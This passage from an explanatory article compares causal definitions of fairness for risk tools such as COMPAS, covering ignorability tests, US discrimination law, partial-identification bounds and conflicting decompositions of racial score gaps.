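They also derive a test that can reject ignorability but cannot confirm it. The Adult dataset, which researchers often use to study fairness, includes everyone in a census extract who meets certain rules, such as working more than zero hours. Women entered it at 0.475 times the rate of men. If ignorability held, each woman would have been 1/0.475, or about 2.1, times as likely to be included had she been a man. Women who met the rules were certain to be included, so their chance as men would be 210%, which is impossible.

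A tool that is counterfactually fair under this kind of model merely flags the same share of each group in the data, whatever its developers intended.

Zhang and Bareinboim's criterion is less strict, because it allows race to be associated with age and sex. But their data also cover only people whom the police arrested and the county scored. If officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds, Black and white arrestees of the same age differ in unrecorded ways, and the weights match people who are not alike. The treatment-based rates avoid this problem because they describe only the people in the file.

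### Withheld help and the demands of the law

Coston and colleagues reject attribute counterfactuals for risk tools on the practical ground that using them can deny people help, as in the earlier example of the girl and the tutor. Their technical objection is that estimating these counterfactuals requires either a complete causal model or the removal of important predictors such as prior history. The explanation criterion supports this objection, since it rules out a COMPAS-like tool that uses prior convictions.

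The first point applies mainly to tools built to give the same answer they would have given had the attribute been different. Zhang and Bareinboim's decomposition can also be used only to diagnose a tool, without withholding anything from anyone, but they also propose a training method that limits each part of the gap.

Their main reply is that the law requires causation. Citing a 2015 Supreme Court decision on housing, they write that a plaintiff in a US discrimination case must show "a strong causal connection" between a practice and a disparity. Unequal error rates alone would not establish liability. But showing that a practice caused a disparity does not require showing what would have happened had the plaintiff been of another race.

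The reply is stronger for disparate treatment, the legal doctrine that prohibits treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Makhlouf and colleagues note that these claims require a causal connection between the attribute and the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim quote a counterfactual test about the attribute, on which a similar person outside the protected class "would not have suffered the same fate". A court that applies this test compares the plaintiff with a similarly situated person, which is closer to the direct rate than to the indirect one.

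A second doctrine, disparate impact, covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group. An employer or agency can defend such a practice as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim turn this into a rule for each path from race to the prediction. Along paths the defence covers, the effect of race on the prediction should equal its effect on the actual outcome, and along all other paths it should be zero. A court or legislature must choose which paths to excuse, because the diagram doesn't determine this.

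### Bounds when the effects are not identified

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates an interval for each effect, so the data need not determine a single value. An algorithm first finds the causal diagrams compatible with the data, and the researchers discard those that contradict background knowledge. A sampler then draws thousands of complete causal models, including hidden common causes, that fit both the data and the diagram, and calculates the effect in each. The reported interval contains the middle 95% of the results. In a test on 50,000 simulated records, the intervals for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values.

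This interval is narrower than a worst-case bound. Where models fit the data equally well, its width depends partly on how often the sampler draws each kind of model, and more data would not change that. The researchers say an analyst can approximate the worst case by taking the smallest and largest results.

They applied the method to the COMPAS score, counting scores above 5 as high. The effects are on the chance of a high score among all defendants, not on error rates, because the analysis does not separate defendants who reoffended from those who did not.

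For race, the learned diagram has no arrow from race to the score or to prior convictions, so the direct and indirect effects are zero by construction. The interval for the spurious effect, 23.5 to 27.7 percentage points, is an estimate of the raw difference between the groups, which is 25.4 points. Rho and colleagues describe the spurious effect as the rise in the chance of a high score if a person of another race had been African-American, but if race affects nothing in the diagram, changing it changes nobody's score.

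Plečko and Bareinboim analysed the same score with a diagram in which race may affect juvenile offences, prior offences, charge severity and the score itself. They assumed no hidden common causes apart from an unexplained association of race with age and sex. The table gives each part's contribution to the gap, in percentage points.

| | Rho and colleagues | Plečko and Bareinboim |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | African-American and all others | Non-white and white |
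| Direct | 0 | 6.0 (± 3.0) |
| Indirect | 0 | 7.7 (± 1.5) |
| Spurious | 23.5 to 27.7 | 3.8 (± 1.6) |

One analysis attributes the entire gap to factors that race did not cause, and the other attributes most of it to race. The two analyses compare different groups, but that can hardly explain such a reversal. The answer depends mostly on the causal diagram, and Rho and colleagues acknowledge that another discovery algorithm could produce a different one. The direct effect in the second analysis is also questionable, because COMPAS uses family history and social status, which the data lack, and an effect of race through those factors would look direct.

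Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect can still be unfair. If race and postcode are associated and the tool can infer a defendant's postcode, the tool can disadvantage African-American defendants even though race causes nothing in the diagram. They think the spurious effect may explain the racial differences in false positives and false negatives, but they do not calculate how much of those differences it explains.

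The intervals for age and sex are too wide to support many conclusions. The direct effect of being over 30 instead of under 30 on the chance of a high score is between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The researchers call this a negative effect, although the interval just includes zero. The indirect effect of being male is between −5.8 and 17.4 points, and the spurious effect is between −12.8 and 15.2.

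### Choosing between the two families

The treatment-based rates measure how often a tool is wrong about members of each group, judged by what would happen to them without treatment. A hospital needs these rates to find out whether it overlooks older patients in danger. A defendant who claims that her race worsened her score needs the attribute-based rates, which show whether, and by what route, group membership changes a person's classification.

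Counterfactual equalized odds can conflict with a requirement that race have no direct effect on a tool's output. Mishler and colleagues equalise cFPR and cFNR by reversing labels at different rates for African-American and white defendants, so race directly affects their tool's output.

The attribute-based rates also share the problem with recorded outcomes, because Zhang and Bareinboim sort defendants by whether they actually reoffended. To explain a gap in cFPR instead of the observational gap, an analyst would have to replace Y with Y^0. She would then need separate weights for treatment and group membership, and would have to rely on the assumptions behind both.
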